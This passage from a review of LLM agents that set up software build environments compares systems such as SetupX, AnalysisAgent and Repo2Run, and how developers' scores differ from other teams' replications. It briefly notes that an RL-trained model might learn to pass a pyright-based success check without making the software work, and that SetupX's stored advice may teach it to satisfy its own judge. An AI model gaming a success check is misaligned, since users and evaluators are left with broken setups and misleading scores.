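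It is hard to say how much a separate verifier helps. Zhou and colleagues didn't test SetupX without the verifier it uses during setup, and Cheng and colleagues compared EnvAgent as a whole with other agents.

### Training models on setup tasks

Another option is to train the model for environment setup, as PIPer (2025) does with reinforcement learning. According to Li and colleagues, PIPer's model writes a complete setup script at once, so the training mainly has to prevent errors rather than teach the model to respond to them. DockSmith (2026) uses an agent to build Docker environments, so the model can react when a build fails.

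The success check is especially important in training. Li and colleagues describe PIPer's workflow as based on pyright. A model rewarded for passing such a check may learn to pass it without making the software work.

### How much the agent's design matters

*Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) compared four agent designs with the same models and budgets. In each of the 35 tasks in its benchmark, AnalysisBench, an agent has to install a tool that looks for bugs or measures performance, build a software project and run the tool on it. The researchers checked the results by hand against working reference setups.

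With Gemini-3-Flash, their new system, AnalysisAgent, completed 94% of the tasks, and ExecutionAgent completed 77%. Across four models, the averages were 79% and 57%. The older agents had three recurring problems:

- **They worked in the wrong order.** Mini-SWE-Agent spent 17 of its 25 steps on one task waiting for other installations to release Ubuntu's package manager.
- **They missed the cause of an error in a long log.** Another agent used all 120 of its steps trying to build the analysis tool WALA. It tried different build tools and Java versions but never noticed that a C++ compiler was missing.
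- **They misjudged whether they had finished.** Some agents stopped after the tool printed its help text, without running it on the project.

AnalysisAgent has a fixed sequence of stages and limits what the agent can do in each one. It also shortens logs and has a separate judge check the final output. The results don't show which of these changes helped most.

Bouzenia and colleagues designed AnalysisAgent after studying how the other agents failed on these tasks, so it may be especially suited to this benchmark. ExecutionAgent was built for a different task, and the researchers turned off the parts that search for test instructions. But Bouzenia and Pradel also created ExecutionAgent, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

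### Scores from other teams are lower

Most of these results come from the people who built the systems. The table compares their scores with results from other teams.

| System | Developers' result | Another team's result |
|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent | 66% of 50 projects, GPT-4o-mini | 18% of the same projects, GPT-4o-mini (Chen and colleagues) |
| Repo2Run | 86.0% of 420 repositories, GPT-4o | 42.5% of 200 repositories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 (Pan and colleagues) |
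| SetupX | 92% of 100 repositories, Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% of 200 repositories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 (Pan and colleagues) |

The ExecutionAgent results are the easiest to compare because both evaluations used the same projects and model. But ExecutionAgent's developers allowed three attempts, while Chen and colleagues ran the agent once and used a language model to judge success. The benchmark also doesn't fix the version of each project, so some projects may have become harder to set up.

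For SetupX, the order of the systems changed too. Zhou and colleagues had it 19 percentage points ahead of Claude Code, but Pan and colleagues had it 19 points behind. Several differences between the tests could have contributed:

- **The output.** SetupX produces a working container instead of a Dockerfile. Pan and colleagues tried to recreate the container from the commands it had saved, and this produced an image for only 126 of 200 repositories. Of those images, 83% could load the tests, compared with 84% of Claude Code's 171 images. Nearly all of SetupX's disadvantage therefore came from setups that did not produce an image.
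- **The step limit.** Pan and colleagues allowed 100 model calls per repository. SetupX used 85 steps on average, so many runs probably reached the limit.
- **The repositories.** Pan and colleagues favoured harder projects.
- **The success check.** Zhou and colleagues used their own prosecutor and judge, which ran on the same model as the setup agent.

When SetupX creates advice from an earlier setup, it is instructed to learn from the prosecutor's complaints first. The stored advice may therefore help it avoid the faults that this prosecutor tends to notice. Some of the gain from 82% to 92% could reflect better preparation for the test, although the advice came from other repositories.

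Neither comparison settles which system is better. SetupX may be good at creating a working container, but the results from Pan and colleagues are more relevant to users who need a Dockerfile.

### Do general agents still need a special harness?

Some evidence suggests that specialized harnesses are becoming less important. In tests by Pan and colleagues, Claude Code did better than all three existing setup agents they tried, including SetupX. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Claude Code passed on 73% of repositories and ExecutionAgent passed on 59%.

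Better models may also need less help from the harness. EnvPilot's design raised the success rate by 22 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini, but by only 12.5 points with the stronger DeepSeek-V3-0324. HerAgent scored 20 points higher on SetupBench when Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4, a gain about as large as the difference between many harnesses.

Pan and colleagues also used a general agent to prepare their benchmark. They gave Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 a command that rebuilt the image and checked twice that pytest could load the tests. Creating a reference setup typically took seven minutes and cost $1.05. Claude Code had several attempts, and the researchers probably kept only repositories where one worked, so these results don't give a success rate. Still, they show that a strong general agent can handle many of these projects if it has a good way to check its work.

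There is good evidence that the harness still matters. Graph2Env did better than Claude Code with the same model, especially on difficult repositories. With the model unchanged, HerAgent's success rate ranged from 25.9% to 90.7% depending on how it handled repairs.

Zhou and colleagues also compared SetupX with Qwen Code, a general agent, on 22 projects that needed several repositories to work together. Three people evaluated the results, so this comparison doesn't depend on the prosecutor and judge. Both agents completed all or most of the setup for 17 projects, but SetupX fully completed six and Qwen Code only one. For one project, both agents started the TerminusDB database server for its Python client. SetupX then ran the integration tests, of which 122 passed, while Qwen Code stopped after pytest had found the tests.

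General agents could adopt many of these methods without a complicated harness. In Pan and colleagues' tests, Claude Code failed on 57 of the 200 repositories, and in 22 of those its image did not build. If it had rebuilt each image before finishing and repaired all 22, its success rate could have risen from 71.5% to as much as 82.5%, slightly above Graph2Env's 81.0%. The gain would probably have been smaller, because some of the repaired images would still have failed the test check.

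None of these studies compares a special harness with a leading general agent from late 2026 under equal conditions. A fair test would require both to produce a Dockerfile and give them the same time, budget, and command for rebuilding and checking it.
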